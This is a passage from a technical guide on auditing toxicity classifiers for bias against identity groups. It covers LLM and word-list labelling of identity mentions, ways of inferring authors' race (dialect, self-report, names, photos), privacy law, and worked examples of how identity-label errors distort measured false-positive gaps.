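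Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) later tested how much suggested labels influence annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. In the main test, 40% of the labels assigned by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, were also chosen by a majority of annotators who worked unaided, compared with 81% to 87% when annotators could see its suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, with an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the unaided labels. Unlike the raters in *TIDE*, these annotators did not work faster with suggestions.

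Identity mentions are less open to interpretation than themes in a conversation, so suggestions may sway annotators less when they label identity. Schroeder and colleagues still give a good reason to distrust the rise from 0.40 to 0.76. An auditor can use suggestions to label a large set faster, but the people who check the labels should not see the suggestions.

### Large language models

An LLM can label identity mentions from an instruction such as "List every religious group that this comment refers to, directly or indirectly", without a word list or training examples from the auditor. It can recognise "two men raising a child" as a reference to gay people. It can also use the comment above a reply, which Jigsaw's raters never saw, to work out who "they" are in "They should all go home".

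Labelling large collections with language models used to be too expensive. For *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), researchers had two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen, judge the toxicity of 1,251,487 comments from Civil Comments, each with and without the preceding comment. The same procedure could give identity labels to the roughly 1.4 million comments that have none.

The detailed scores for naming targeted groups come mostly from older models. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a dataset of offensive posts to list the groups a text targets. On 100 comments they had labelled by hand, it got the full list right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. A third of the groups it missed were racial and 23% were religious.

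*Something Just Like TRuST* has the fullest comparison from 2025. Models had to name the group that a text targets, choosing among 23 groups and "no target", for 982 texts labelled by trained students. GPT-4o was right on 75% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 74%. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018 that the researchers had trained on their own labelled examples, was right on 76%. Llama 3.1 scored 65% in its 70-billion-parameter version and 48% in its 8-billion one. Models that reason before they answer did no better. The students' agreement with each other was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from debatable labels.

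The wording of the question mattered more than the choice between the two best models. When the researchers offered eight broad categories, such as ethnicity and religion, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75% to 66%. It often confused "ethnicity" and "other" with "no target". An auditor who needs broad categories should ask for specific groups and merge the answers afterwards, since a text correctly labelled as being about Muslims can also be labelled as being about religion.

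Accuracy also varied between groups. The small Llama model's accuracy on "black" and "white" differed by 42 points. Such figures are rough, because the test set had only 64 texts about Black people, 21 about white people, 41 about Muslims and 9 about men. GPT-3 had written about 40% of the test texts, and accuracy was 20% higher on those than on the texts people had written, so accuracy on real comments is probably lower than the overall scores.

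An overall score can also reflect performance on just one common group. In *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of hateful Persian tweets with seven target categories, 76% of the tweets attack a political target. A model that always predicted "politics" would give a correct target for those tweets but never detect an attack on a religion.

Newer models look much better on related tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political-science studies with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers independently labelled the same 100 texts per study and also hired 165 crowd workers. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and more often than the crowd workers did. The models also disagreed with one another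 on the texts that divided the people, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both models and people.

Crowd workers made the identity labels in Civil Comments, so a current LLM with careful instructions may well label mentions better than the published columns do. But the study did not test this directly, and it has no separate results for identity groups. Good average performance can hide a problem with one group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on hateful sentences, changing only the name of the group. All four agreed with human labels on more than 95% of a standard test, after adjusting for the balance of hateful and harmless texts. Yet swapping the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates for Hy4 and 0.9% for MiniMax. These were judgments about hate, but a model could also be better at noticing mentions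 of one group than another.

LLMs also make a different trade-off from word lists when a word has several meanings. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) reports that language models found more of the relevant posts than earlier methods but sometimes included more irrelevant ones. The researchers thought this trade-off worthwhile because people would review the results. It is worse for an auditor who calculates the false-positive gap directly from the labels, because every false match puts a background comment into the identity group.

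### When the prompt decides the result

Two sensible auditors may choose different models and prompts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social-science data, including naming the target of a hateful post. For each task they ran up to 18 models with five to seven prompts, producing 13 million labels in total.

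They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two sets of texts. For example, they tested whether tweets containing the word "Trump" describe content moderation as a problem more often than other tweets do. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels. A machine-based conclusion counted as wrong if it found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

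The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. The 31% is the average of the error rate where there was a real difference and the rate where there was none. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where none existed, missed 32% of the real differences and reversed the direction of 4%. Even some tasks with F1 scores above 0.93 had error rates above 50%.

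For a typical model, the best and worst prompts for the same task differed by more than 10 points of F1. Yet general rules about prompting, such as including examples or writing longer instructions, explained less than 1% of the differences in risk that the researchers could account for, so a safe prompt is hard to pick in advance. By choosing among the models and prompts, someone could also have deliberately produced a false significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and for 70% even when limited to the seven best models.

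These results don't mean that 31% of bias audits based on LLM labels are wrong. The models in the study are from 2024 and 2025, and Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as perfect after discarding texts on which people disagreed. In their tests, the model labelled the outcome for two known sets of texts, whereas in an audit it decides which comments belong to the group. Many of the reversals came from borderline results, where a slight change moves a difference across the significance threshold. A gap of 15 points should persist after a change of prompt more often than a gap of two.

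They also don't contradict Nakamura and colleagues, who measured how often labels agree, not how the labels affect an audit's conclusions. A labeller that is right 95% of the time can still mislead an audit if the other 5% are mostly harmless comments about one group. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results for all of them. For an audit, that could mean choosing three models and three prompts before seeing any results, then publishing the gap for each of the nine combinations.

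### Check the comments without labels too

People have to check some of the labels, whether a word list or a model produced them. The usual shortcut is to read a sample of the comments that the software labelled. Suppose a labeller marks 2,000 of a site's 100,000 comments as mentioning Muslims. Readers check 200 of those and find 180 correct, so precision is about 90% and about 1,800 of the labelled comments mention Muslims.

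That sample could not include any mentions the labeller missed, because those are all among the other 98,000 comments. If the readers also check 1,000 of these at random and find 10 that mention Muslims, the labeller has missed about 980 mentions. It found 1,800 of about 2,780, so its recall is about 65%. A labeller that marked only comments containing the exact word "Muslim" might score even higher on the first check but much lower on the second.

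Ten finds are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of missed mentions is plausibly between 0.5% and 1.8%, which puts recall between about 50% and 79%.

As with the mentions that Jigsaw's raters missed, readers find more by concentrating on likely candidates. A deliberately broad word list or a second language model might mark 3,000 of the 98,000 comments as possible mentions. If readers check 300 of those and find 90 real mentions, the 3,000 contain about 900. If they then read 700 comments drawn at random from the other 95,000 and find no mentions, that part probably contains no more than about 400. Recall is then between roughly 55% and 70%. The random sample is still necessary because the two labellers may miss the same mentions. Comparing several models has the same weakness. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement between models points to difficult comments, but models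 don't disagree about a mention they all miss.

The readers' work needs a few rules to make it trustworthy:

- Write down what counts as a mention before anyone starts, including cases such as "church", "same-sex marriage" and a reply that only makes sense after the comment above it.
- Have at least two people who know the group and its slang read each comment, without seeing the software's label or each other's answers.
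- Mix labelled and unlabelled comments together, so that the readers can't guess what the software decided.
- Keep the comments used to improve a prompt separate from those used to measure it. Otherwise the auditor picks the prompt that happens to suit those comments, and its recall looks better than it is.
- Calculate precision and recall for each group, and save the exact model version and prompt, since a provider may change or withdraw a model.

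The auditor should also sample separately from the comments that the toxicity classifier flagged and those it passed. A labeller may find 90% of the identity mentions in one set and 60% in the other, which can distort the false-positive gap even when the labeller's overall recall looks acceptable.

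## Finding out who wrote the text

An author's identity, unlike a mention of an identity group, often doesn't appear in the text, so an auditor who wants to know whether a toxicity classifier is harsher on Black users than on white users has to get it from another source.

Researchers have inferred writers' identity groups from dialect, asked the writers directly, and guessed from names, profiles and photographs. Most of this work concerns race on American Twitter (now X), where switching methods has changed the measured disparity by a factor of three.

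### Dialect as a stand-in for race

African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built a widely used tool for finding it on Twitter. Twitter did not record its users' race, so they started with the locations people tweeted from.

The researchers took tweets from 2013 that carried location coordinates and matched each one to a census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 residents. For each area they looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, then averaged these over all of an author's tweets. Someone who tweets equally often from an area that is 80% Black and one that is 40% Black gets a figure of 60% for Black residents. After removing retweets, popular accounts and posts with links, they had 59.2 million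 tweets by 2.8 million people.

A statistical model then learned which words go with which population. It has four categories, one per group, and puts every word of every tweet into one of them. The chance that a word lands in a category is roughly proportional to

A word's score for each category is (how common the word is in that category) × (number of other words of the tweet in that category + 10 × the author's census figure for that group).

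The researchers chose the value 10, which gives the neighbourhood as much weight as ten words of text. Suppose the author above, whose areas average 60% Black and 30% white, writes a ten-word tweet, and the model has assigned nine of the words, three to the Black category and six to the white one. The second factor is 3 + 6 = 9 for the Black category and 6 + 3 = 9 for the white one, so the choice between them depends on the remaining word itself. If that word is "talmbout" (talking about), which is about 810 times as common in the Black category as elsewhere, the model puts it in the Black category. The model goes through the whole collection 300 times, updating its word frequencies as it goes. A tweet's score is the share of its words in each category, so a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still get a low AAE score.

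The results match what linguists know about AAE. Constructions such as "I be tripping" were about 12 times as common among authors with high AAE scores as among those with high white scores. The Asian category failed. It collected foreign words of all kinds, and its correlation with the Asian share of authors' neighbourhoods was only 0.29, so the tool is not useful for auditing how a classifier treats Asian authors.

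In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber used these scores to compare 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly write AAE with 14.5 million by people who mostly write white-aligned English. They trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of tweets that people had labelled for abuse, and counted how often each classifier flagged tweets from each group.

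| Training data | Class | AAE authors | White-aligned authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism and sexism (16,849 tweets) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Racism and sexism, labelled by activists (6,909) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Hate speech and offensive language (24,783) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Harassment (20,360) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Abuse, hate and spam (91,951) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

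These figures are shares of all tweets flagged. They don't measure false-positive gaps because nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse. The two groups may also use different words. The spelling of the n-word that ends in "-a" was 15 times as common in the AAE tweets, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained it. The ratio for "offensive" in the third row fell from 2.7 to 1.2, and the classifier now flagged the white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often than the AAE tweets (64.5% against 57.8%). Vocabulary seems to explain much of the disparity, though most of the differences remained in some form.

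*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) measured false positives, which was possible because its test tweets had toxicity labels. The classifier trained on the offensive-language data wrongly labeled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the abuse data wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned ones as abusive. The offensive-language classifier also missed 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had found objectionable, but only 1.1% of the AAE ones.

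Some of the bias comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets could offend anyone, and scored the answers from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The average for AAE tweets was 0.55, but it fell to 0.44 when the instructions pointed out the tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Like other errors in the toxicity label, the annotators' bias can hide part of a gap, so the 37 points may be too low.

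However, dialect doesn't always match race. Many African Americans don't write in AAE, or do so only among friends, and some people who write in it are not African American. A Black journalist who tweets in standard English ends up in the white-aligned group. According to linguistic research cited by Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, AAE is also more common among people with lower incomes and less education, so the AAE group is a skewed sample of Black users.

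Davidson and colleagues acknowledge a second problem, which is that the dialect model and the toxicity classifier both use the words of the tweet. If the classifier tends to flag tweets containing "ass" and the dialect model treats "ass" as a sign of AAE, the AAE group will include tweets placed there partly because of a word that also makes the classifier more likely to flag them. Errors in the identity label are then correlated with the classifier's flags, which can inflate the measured gap.

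None of this matters if the auditor's question is whether the classifier penalises AAE itself. Dialect is then the right label.

### Asking the authors

For *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) paid American volunteers $3 each to give their Twitter handle and fill in a questionnaire that used the census categories for race. They then downloaded each person's most recent tweets, up to 3,200 per person and 5.4 million in all. They dropped 22 people who admitted afterwards that the handle wasn't theirs, and 10 celebrity accounts that other people had presumably given as their own. Of the 4,132 participants, 374 were Black.

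Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on these tweets and, separately, on Blodgett's tweets with dialect scores above 80%. The table shows the average probability that each classifier gave to its main toxic class.

| Classifier | Label | Black or AAE | White | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.2 points | 2.1 |
| Offensive language | Self-reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 6.5 points | 1.5 |
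| Abuse | Dialect | 24.6% | 11.4% | 13.2 points | 2.2 |
| Abuse | Self-reported race | 10.8% | 7.4% | 3.4 points | 1.5 |

The disparity remains when people report their own race, which is good evidence that shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the dialect results. But the disparity is only about a third or a quarter as large in points, probably mostly because Black authors write many tweets that contain no AAE. Across the survey tweets, the correlation between AAE score and being Black was only 0.21. The two sets of tweets also come from different people and years, which could account for some of the difference. The self-report rows are more relevant to an operator worried about how often Black users lose their posts. Neither set has toxicity labels, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that the groups' tweets are equally toxic on average.

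The choice of label can also affect whether a remedy seems to work. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of removing bias from a classifier. The best automatic method kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a model to learn. It reduced false positives on AAE tweets from 16.8% to 13.7%. On 12,000 of the survey tweets, however, the difference between Black and white authors fell only from 5.4 points to 5.3. An auditor with only a dialect label would have overestimated the improvement for Black users.

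Relabelling the training data did more. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 take AAE tweets that were labelled toxic and rewrite them in white-aligned English. They then changed the label of 954 tweets whose rewritten version a classifier judged harmless. The difference by author race fell to 3.7 points. If the 12,000 tweets mirror the survey, only about 1,100 were by Black authors, and about 22 fewer of those were flagged. The result is promising but small, and the researchers advise against using the method on real systems.

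Self-report is the best label for author identity, but it comes from people who chose to answer. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's participants had all posted more than 100 tweets and were willing to show researchers their accounts. People who expect trouble if identified, such as gay users in a hostile country, will be scarce in any such sample. People most harmed by the classifier will also be scarce, because some of them will have left the site.

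A survey can understate a classifier's bias if the users it flags most have quit. Suppose 1,000 Muslims post equally often on a site, and the classifier flags 30% of the harmless posts by 100 of them and 5% of those by the other 900. Their average rate is 7.5%, which is 3.5 points above the 4% rate for everyone else. If half of the heavily flagged users quit and one in five of the remaining users answers a survey, the respondents are 10 heavily flagged users and 180 others. The respondents' average rate is 6.3%, so the gap appears to be 2.3 points. An operator can check for this problem by comparing how often the classifier flagged people who answered, people who didn't, and closed accounts.

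The other difficulty is that surveys reach few people from small groups. The survey's result for Black users depends on 374 people, even though the full dataset has 5.4 million tweets. Unless the auditor averages by author first, someone with 3,200 tweets counts 32 times as much as someone with 100. The survey had only 140 Asian participants, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar dropped the 153 multiracial participants because the group was small and varied. If 2% of a site's users are Muslim and one in ten people answers, the site has to invite 187,000 users to hear from 374 Muslims.

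Some people state their identity without being asked. *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (2020) describes a search of Twitter for such statements, which matched 2.5 million users. Of these, 54% counted as Black and 27% as white, although roughly one American in eight is Black. People in some groups evidently state their race much more often than people in others, and a word search also picks up statements that mean something else. Old datasets also lose users over time. When the researchers looked for the users in two earlier datasets, they could not find 60% of those in one and 5% of those in the other, by Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar.

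### Guessing from names and photographs

Names are the easiest source of identity information to use, when they are real. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar found a census surname in the Twitter names of 66% of their participants. They guessed that each person belonged to the most common race for that surname, and scored the guesses with AUC, the chance that a random member of a group ranks above a random non-member. The AUC was 0.54 for Black users, 0.61 for Latino users and 0.63 for Asian users, where 0.5 is chance.

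Language models infer some attributes more accurately than others. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) gave GPT models only the usernames and display names of 263 X users. The models got gender right for about 94% of users and race for 69%, often confusing Hispanic and white people. They got all the attributes right, including age group, for 23%.

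Tools that guess gender and race from names make more mistakes for some groups than for others. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites a 2023 test by Lockhart and colleagues that compared such guesses with scholars' own answers. The tools got gender wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, and misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. They made the most mistakes about race for Black and Filipino scholars. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) reports that surnames predict race less accurately for Asian and Hispanic women than for men, largely because many women take a husband's name. The misclassified women also differ politically from other women in their group, so an audit of political comments that relied on surnames would miss authors whose politics are not typical of their group.

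Keeping only the confident guesses can make the sample less representative. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) checked name-based gender guesses against a survey of public transport passengers in Washington. The guesses were right for 94% of passengers overall and about 87% of those with Black and Asian names. The researchers decided against dropping guesses with less than 90% confidence because that would have removed mostly women and people of colour.

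Photographs are independent of the words the classifier reads. For that reason, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, inferred users' demographics from their profile pictures instead of their tweets, using Face++, a commercial face-analysis service. They worked with hate-speech datasets in five languages and reduced race to white and non-white. To check the service, they had three crowd workers judge 50 pictures per language.

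| Language | Race: agreement with crowd workers | Gender: agreement with crowd workers | Users whom Face++ classed as white |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 94% | 51% |
| Italian | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Polish | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Portuguese | 78% | 92% | 51% |
| Spanish | 82% | 90% | 55% |

The best scores for race are the least informative. Nearly all the Italian users appeared to be white, so a program that called everyone white would have done about as well as Face++. The crowd workers were also guessing from the picture, so the check can't show whether the service was right about anyone. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's results suggest that testing against guesses can make a model look more accurate than it is. They trained a model on strangers' guesses about users' race. For Black users, its AUC was 0.95 when tested against more of those guesses, but 0.80 when tested against what people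 said about themselves.

With these labels, three of Huang's four English classifiers had false-positive gaps of 3 to 6 points between white and non-white users, and the fourth barely worked. The published figures don't show which group had the higher rate. The gaps are far smaller than Sap's 37 points, though the training data and groups also differ. The n-word and the b-word were more typical of users whom Face++ classed as white, the opposite of what Davidson and colleagues found with dialect scores. Huang and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer labels that don't depend on the text. It could also mean that the picture-based labels were misleading, because a profile picture may show a celebrity or a friend, and because "non-white" combines Black users with Asian and Latino ones.

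### When the speaker changes the meaning

The toxicity label for a text containing a reclaimed slur can depend on who wrote it. Many gay people call themselves "queer", and many Black people use the n-word among friends, but the same words from an outsider may be abuse.

Some of these uses are clear from the text alone. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses HateCheck, a published test suite whose harmless sentences include "We fought hard for queer rights". Readers can tell that this sentence is harmless without knowing who wrote it. Yet the four models in the original HateCheck study classified only about 18% to 40% of such reclaimed-slur sentences correctly. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained plenty of it.

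The meaning of other posts depends on who wrote them. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 90% to a friendly greeting containing the n-word and 7% to "What's up, bro!" The two greetings mean the same thing between Black friends, but a stranger who sent the first one to a Black user might well be insulting them.

Language models have not solved this. Chance and Chang found no system that reliably matched their annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs in the collection, and it was below zero for nearly every system on the n-word. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, so a platform that used it would silence the people who had reclaimed the words.

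Adding a definition of reclaimed use to the prompt improved some systems and made others worse. The moderation model ShieldGemma improved most, but its scores fell for both reclaimed and abusive posts, by an average of 0.13 and 0.06 respectively. It had mostly become more lenient, which helped because it had been flagging too much.

Telling a language model who wrote a text may not show how the model treats that person's dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave about 2,200 prompts to two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, sometimes with a statement such as "I'm Black" and sometimes with the instruction rewritten in AAE. Stating that the user was Black made the models refuse more often, while dialect cut refusals to almost none. The experiment concerned answers to users, not moderation, and the researchers wrote its AAE with a model's help. Still, the two cues had opposite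 effects, so an auditor can learn little about one by testing the other. The paper also cites evidence that harmful-content detectors still flag AAE more often, and that reward models, which score text when language models are trained, are on average 4% less accurate on African-American text.

In a few cases, the writer's identity is public and doesn't have to be inferred. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva and others, who ran the tweets of well-known American drag queens through a toxicity-scoring service. Many of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because drag queens use mock insults to show friendship. But famous performers don't write like everyone else, so the study can't show how common this failure is.

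### Should anyone infer identity?

The plainest objection to guessing people's identities is that they haven't agreed to it. Someone who posts a holiday photo hasn't consented to a company guessing their race. A file that links accounts to guessed religions or sexualities could also leak, or end up with an advertiser or a government. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar publicly released their data only in aggregated form, made the original accounts and labels available to academics who register, and advised against using their predictions for individuals.

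Another objection is that wrong guesses can themselves do harm. A tool that offers only "male" and "female" misclassifies every nonbinary person, so an audit based on it can't measure how the classifier treats them. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) reviews name-based inference and cites overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool, and up to 100% for some groups. It concludes that name-based results that haven't been checked against self-reports "should not be taken seriously".

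A classifier can be biased even if nobody has measured its bias. Huang and colleagues argue that if a classifier performs very differently across inferred groups, it is biased with respect to those groups, even when they don't match the identities they are named after. This is a reasonable argument for looking for disparities, but a weak one for quantifying them. A large difference between users with dark-skinned and light-skinned profile pictures deserves investigation, but a small one may only be due to bad labels.

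The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religious belief or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveal such facts indirectly, so the rule probably covers guessing these traits from a name or photograph. Gender is not one of these restricted categories, though it is still personal data.

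An exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of "high-risk" AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing, but not ordinary comment moderation, so most websites could not rely on that version of the exception.

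In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the Council can change the proposal, so an auditor should check the wording in force before relying on it.

Explicit consent is an option under either version. A site can ask a random sample of users for their identity, explain why it is asking, run the classifier on their posts, and keep only the counts for each group. Comparing a few hundred volunteers' answers with a dialect score or a name-based guess can also show how often those methods are wrong on that site, which published error rates cannot show.

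## How wrong labels change the measured gap

Wrong identity labels distort the false-positive gap by an amount that depends partly on how many labels are wrong, and often more on whether the toxicity classifier treats the mislabelled comments differently from the rest.

In an invented example, a test set holds 100,000 non-toxic comments, and 5,000 of them mention a particular group. The toxicity classifier wrongly flags 1,000 of the 5,000 (20%) and 4,750 of the other 95,000 (5%), so the true gap is 15 points. The auditor doesn't know which comments mention the group and relies on a labeller, such as a word list or a language model. The labeller tags 4,000 of the 5,000 mentions, so its recall is 80%. It wrongly tags only 2% of the other comments, but that is 1,900 comments, so 4,000 of the 5,900 tagged comments mention the group, and its precision is 68%.

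### One label, three measured gaps

The table shows three ways the classifier's 5,750 wrong flags could fall on these comments. The true rates are 20% and 5% in all three.

| Non-toxic comments | Number | Flagged in case A | Flagged in case B | Flagged in case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that the labeller tagged | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 960 (24%) | 400 (10%) |
| Mentions that it missed | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 40 (4%) | 600 (60%) |
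| Other comments that it wrongly tagged | 1,900 | 95 (5%) | 285 (15%) | 95 (5%) |
| Other comments that it left untagged | 93,100 | 4,655 (5%) | 4,465 (4.8%) | 4,655 (5%) |
| All tagged comments | 5,900 | 15.2% | 21.1% | 8.4% |
| All untagged comments | 94,100 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Measured gap | | 10.0 points | 16.3 points | 2.8 points |

Case A has random label error, meaning that within each true group, mistakes in the identity label are unrelated to whether the classifier flagged the comment. The classifier flags 20% of the group's comments whether or not the labeller tagged them, and 5% of the other comments whether or not the labeller tagged them by mistake. The tagged set therefore mixes 4,000 comments flagged at a 20% rate with 1,900 flagged at a 5% rate, and the measured gap shrinks to 10 points.

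Cases B and C have linked label error, meaning the labeller's mistakes are more or less common on comments that the classifier gets wrong. Case B can arise when a classifier overreacts to the word "gay" and the labeller is a word list that includes it. Harmless comments containing the word tend to be both tagged by the list and flagged by the classifier, while harmless comments about "two men raising a child" tend to be neither. A comment about a man named Gay gets a wrong tag and possibly a wrong flag too. The measured gap of 16.3 points is close to the true gap only by chance, because the blending lowers it and the shared sensitivity to the word raises it.

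In case C, the classifier mostly flags the mentions that the labeller misses. For example, a word list with few slurs will miss harmless jokes that use a reclaimed slur, and classifiers flag such jokes especially often. The measured gap is 2.8 points, but it would have been slightly below zero if the classifier had flagged 6% of the mentions the labeller found and 76% of those it missed. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally, with counterexamples, that a model that treats the guessed groups alike may still treat the true groups differently.

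Overall precision and recall are the same in all three cases, so the auditor can tell the cases apart only by calculating recall separately for flagged and unflagged mentions. In case A, recall is 80% for both. In case B, the labeller finds 96% of the flagged mentions and 76% of the unflagged ones. In case C, it finds 40% of the flagged mentions and 90% of the unflagged ones.

The three cases could also be three classifiers that an auditor tested on the same labelled comments. All three have a true gap of 15 points, but the auditor would probably recommend the third and reject the second.

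### The shrinkage rule

Under random label error, the size of the distortion follows from two properties of the label. Let P be its precision, which is 0.678 in the example. Let N be the share of untagged comments that are truly outside the group, which is 93,100 out of 94,100, or 0.989. Let g be the classifier's true false-positive rate for the group and b the rate for the background. Then:

tagged rate = P × g + (1 − P) × b

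untagged rate = (1 − N) × g + N × b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (P + N − 1) × (g − b)

In the example, P + N − 1 is 0.667, and 0.667 × 15 points gives the 10 points of case A. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved the same result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, writing the multiplier as 1 − α − β, where α is the share of tagged comments that don't belong to the group and β is the share of untagged comments that do. When α and β add up to 1, the label contains no information about the group, and the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap is.

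If a label is better than chance, the multiplier is between 0 and 1. Random error can therefore hide a gap, but apart from sampling noise it can't create, exaggerate or reverse one.

The multiplier depends heavily on group size. In the table below, the true gap is always 15 points and the error is always random.

| Mentions among 100,000 comments | Recall | Share of other comments wrongly tagged | Precision | Multiplier | Measured gap |
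|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80% | 2% | 68% | 0.67 | 10.0 points |
| 5,000 | 100% | 2% | 72% | 0.72 | 10.9 points |
| 5,000 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0.97 | 14.5 points |
| 500 | 80% | 2% | 17% | 0.17 | 2.5 points |
| 50,000 | 80% | 2% | 98% | 0.81 | 12.1 points |

For a small group, wrong tags cause nearly all the error in the measured gap. A labeller that misses 60% of the mentions but never tags a comment wrongly shrinks the gap by only half a point, because 3,000 missed mentions hardly change the average of 98,000 untagged comments. A labeller that finds every mention but wrongly tags 2% of the other comments shrinks it by four points. An auditor using the same labeller for two groups will also measure a much smaller gap for a group with 500 mentions than for one with 5,000, even if the classifier treats both equally badly.

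In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) worked out which labeller best estimates a gap when the labeller's total error is limited. To their surprise, they found that in some circumstances it is the one whose errors fall as unevenly as possible on the two groups.

A short, strict word list measures the gap well only if the identity mentions it misses resemble the ones it finds, and they often don't. The comments it finds contain the most obvious identity words, and classifiers tend to overreact to those words.

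The labeller's precision has to be measured on non-toxic comments, since the false-positive gap uses only those. If 15% of a site's toxic comments mention the group, against 5% of its non-toxic ones, a labeller with the same recall and the same 2% rate of wrong tags on both has a precision of 88% on the toxic comments and 68% on the non-toxic ones. An auditor who checks a mixture of both will overestimate the multiplier. Dividing the measured gap by the multiplier is safe only if the labelling errors are random. In case A this recovers the 15-point gap, but in case B it gives 24.4 points and in case C 4.2.

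### When mistakes are random

Some label errors are random by design because they are added to protect privacy. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this for the roughly 6% of its American members who have reported their race. Before the company uses a report, software keeps the true answer with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random. At a common privacy setting (ε = 2), 60% of answers would stay the same and 8% would move to each of the other categories. The software doesn't use information about how LinkedIn's other systems treated the member, so the errors it adds can't depend on that treatment.

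Unless someone has deliberately randomized the label errors, their randomness is an assumption. The precise assumption, as Awasthi and colleagues state it, is that once the true group and the true answer (here, whether the comment is toxic) are known, the group label gives no further information about the model's output. They think this may hold if the labeller and the model use unrelated information, or if the mistakes come from crowd workers who err independently. Neither condition is safe to assume for identity mentions, because the labeller and the toxicity classifier read the same comment. Even crowd workers are likely to miss the same obscure slang, and that slang may also affect the classifier's output.

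*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) relies on the shrinkage rule to choose a model's settings when nobody knows the true groups. If random error shrinks every model's gap by the same factor, the model with the smallest measured gap also has the smallest true one. The three classifiers above show that this reasoning can fail under linked error, because that error can differ between classifiers even when the labels are the same.

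### The same dilution in BPSN AUC

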